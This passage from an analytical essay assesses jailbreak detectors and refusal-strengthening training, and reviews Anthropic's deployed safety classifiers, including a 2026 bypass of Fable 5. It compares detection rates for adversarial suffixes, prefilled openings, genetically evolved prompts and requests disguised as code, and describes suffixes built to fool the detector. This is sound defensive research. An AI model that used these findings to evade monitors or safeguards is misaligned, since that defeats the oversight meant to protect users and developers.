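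For comparison, they built a detector that measures only how far the activation at the final position lies along a single direction. They also tested a filter that uses no information about refusal and flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. The table shows the share of prompts each one flagged.

| Model and detector | Plain harmful request | Prefilled opening | Adversarial suffix | Prompt evolved by a genetic search |
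|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SALO | 98.3% | 98.8% | 85.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, final position | 13.3% | 16.9% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, improbable text | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SALO | 99.0% | 99.4% | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, final position | 50.4% | 42.3% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, improbable text | 0% | 39.2% | 100% | 32.8% |

SALO did at least as well in Mistral-7B, where it flagged 96.5% to 99.4% of each kind of prompt.

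The comparison with the final position is inconclusive because the final-position detector also missed half or more of the plain harmful requests, which these models almost always refuse. No attack had suppressed anything in those prompts, so the detector was poor at its chosen threshold. It also used one averaged direction, while SALO has up to 20 million trained parameters. A fairer test would train SALO's network on the final position alone.

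Further results suggest that most of SALO's benefit comes from finding the one place where the signal is strong, and that the pattern across tokens matters little. In Llama, a version that examined each layer and token separately, then kept the strongest response, flagged 80.0% of the suffix prompts and at least 98% of the others. When the researchers averaged over tokens instead, detection of the genetically evolved prompts fell from 100% to zero.

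#### Success against suffixes

A suffix cannot change the activations at the request's own tokens, so any detector that looks for harm there has an advantage against suffix attacks. SALO presumably flags a smaller share of these attacks than of plain requests because of what it reads after the request. The genetically evolved prompts are a harder test because they can place text before the request and change how the model represents it. However, an ordinary linear probe did about as well as SALO on these prompts in Llama and Qwen, but flagged only 32% of them in Mistral.

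The detection rates also count attacks that would have failed anyway. Without a detector, Llama resisted 88.3% of the suffix prompts, more than the 85.4% that SALO flagged. In a smaller, more reassuring test on Qwen, suffixes for 70 requests produced 18 harmful answers, and SALO missed only one.

The researchers repeated this test with suffixes designed to fool SALO as well as the model. Detection fell from 98.6% to 84.3%, but only about five of the 70 prompts produced harmful answers, and again only one of those escaped detection. In one case, the model no longer interpreted the request correctly and responded with a question about a programming tool. The researchers conclude that nobody can hide the refusal signal without erasing the harmful meaning. One short search on 70 requests is too little evidence for that, since a more persistent attacker might find suffixes that hide the signal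 and keep the meaning.

### Why a working defence is weak evidence

How much a successful defence supports an explanation depends on how likely that success would be if the explanation were wrong. Let $E$ mean that the explanation is right and $W$ that the defence works. Then:

$$\frac{P(E \mid W)}{P(\text{not } E \mid W)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(W \mid E)}{P(W \mid \text{not } E)}$$

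Suppose an explanation has a 50% chance of being right, and a defence based on it would work 90% of the time if it is right. If the defence would also work 60% of the time when the explanation is wrong, a successful trial raises the explanation's probability only to 60%. If the defence would work just 10% of the time when the explanation is wrong, a successful trial raises that probability to 90%.

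The filter for improbable text is an extreme case of the first kind. It caught every adversarial suffix, more than SALO did, but only because the suffixes are improbable text.

HARC's penalties give the model extra training in separating harmful requests from harmless ones. That training might help whichever directions the researchers used, so HARC could work for a reason other than the one they propose. Their ablations remove parts of the training but never replace the directions. Repeating the training with random directions, or with directions for an unrelated topic, would show whether the harm and refusal directions specifically matter.

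A detector depends even less on the explanation being right because, like any probe, it can succeed by using information that plays no part in refusal. SALO scored 0.93 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect, at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones on XSTest, so it probably isn't just detecting alarming words. But that score is not evidence that jailbreaks work by weakening a refusal signal at the final token.

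Chua and colleagues' account makes a more specific prediction, which is a better test. HARC should work less well when the model does not recognise the harm, because there is little signal to strengthen. Consistent with this, requests disguised as code remained the hardest attack to stop, with scores of 0.29 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, and their activations still resembled those for harmless requests. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* describes the same limit for SALO on encoded text that the model cannot decode.

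A related prediction had mixed results. If the harm in disguised requests becomes visible only during the reply, training the signals in the reply should help more than training them in the prompt. In Llama it did, scoring 0.22 compared with 0.27 for the prompt (lower is better). In Qwen, training in the prompt helped more, scoring 0.27 compared with 0.33 for the reply. In both models, training at both positions did worse on these requests than training at either one alone. Some of these differences may be noise, since each attack was tested on only 100 requests, but they don't support the proposed reason for training at both positions.

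### What deployed systems rely on

Companies need protection from jailbreaks even if no one can explain them. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, describes Fable 5's safety classifiers as "separate AI systems" that detect misuse, including attempted jailbreaks, and stop the main model from responding. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic combines these classifiers with safety training, access controls and offline monitoring.

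Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a 2026 system in which a linear probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with an external classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. The system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor. In 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, testers found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked across many requests.

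*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that its system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, down from 0.38% for the earlier system. The probes and the external classifiers caught different things, so they worked better together. The Fable 5 announcement describes that model's classifiers as an extension of earlier work but does not specify whether they read activations.

Anthropic argues that attackers can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. This fits the role-play framings that leave a harm signal in place better than the requests disguised as code, where the signal before the reply is weak. In an earlier study of monitors that use little compute, including probes, Anthropic cautioned that developers should test them against attackers who adapt before trusting results from fixed test sets.

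After the June 2026 bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the reported behaviour, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic could train it without knowing which computation inside Fable 5 had produced the behaviour.

Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" shortly after the launch and got an answer from the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes a later classifier that flags far fewer harmless biology requests, but the company widened the margin again for cybersecurity with Fable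 5.1. Anthropic thinks full robustness is probably impossible, so it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.
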